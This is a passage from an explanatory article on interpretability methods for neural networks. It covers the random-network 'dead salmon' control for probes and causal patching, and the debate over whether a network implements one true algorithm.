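The "dead salmon" in that paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently meaningful brain activity with a standard analysis. The equivalent for a neural network is to replace its trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis, including any training of probes or maps. If B random networks give scores of their own, then

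p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the trained network and all 20 random ones score 100%, p is 1 and the perfect score is no evidence that the trained network runs the algorithm. This is roughly what happens with flexible maps on IOI.

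*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to probes rather than patching. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layers in 100 randomised copies of the model. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Probes can work on random layers because those layers can pass on information already present in the words.

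The random-network control should catch maps flexible enough to solve the task by themselves. Researchers can vary it, for example by randomising only one layer or using a partly trained model. Passing it shows only that the trained network differs from random ones in some relevant way, so two rival algorithms could both pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that the control compares whole networks, so it doesn't show whether a learned effect at one site is larger than what the network produces there.

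### Whether there should be one true algorithm

Some researchers see these results as a failure of the tests, and others as a reason to stop expecting a single answer. Realists think a network runs a particular algorithm and aim to discover it. Pragmatists think an explanation is a simplified model, and that a good one lets people predict and control the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

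*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist side, but it doesn't treat all explanations as equally good. Researchers can choose which interventions an explanation has to predict, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, how well each explanation does is a fact about the network. Several explanations may still tie for best. Realists face the same difficulty, because they can't identify the true algorithm if their evidence fits another one equally well.

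The disagreement is easier to assess if we separate the ways explanations can differ. "The network adds" and "the network adds digit by digit from the right" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. If two algorithms predict different results for the same patch, they can't both be right, and running the patch will show which one is wrong. The difficult cases are algorithms that are matched to different neurons or directions but that each correctly predict the result of every patch used to test them. The paper recommends reporting all of these algorithms instead of picking one.

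People who want to steer a model on familiar inputs may not need to choose between the candidate algorithms that pass the test. The choice matters when the candidates predict different behaviour on new inputs, for instance if one would still work with unfamiliar names and another wouldn't. The next experiment should test the model on inputs where the predictions differ.
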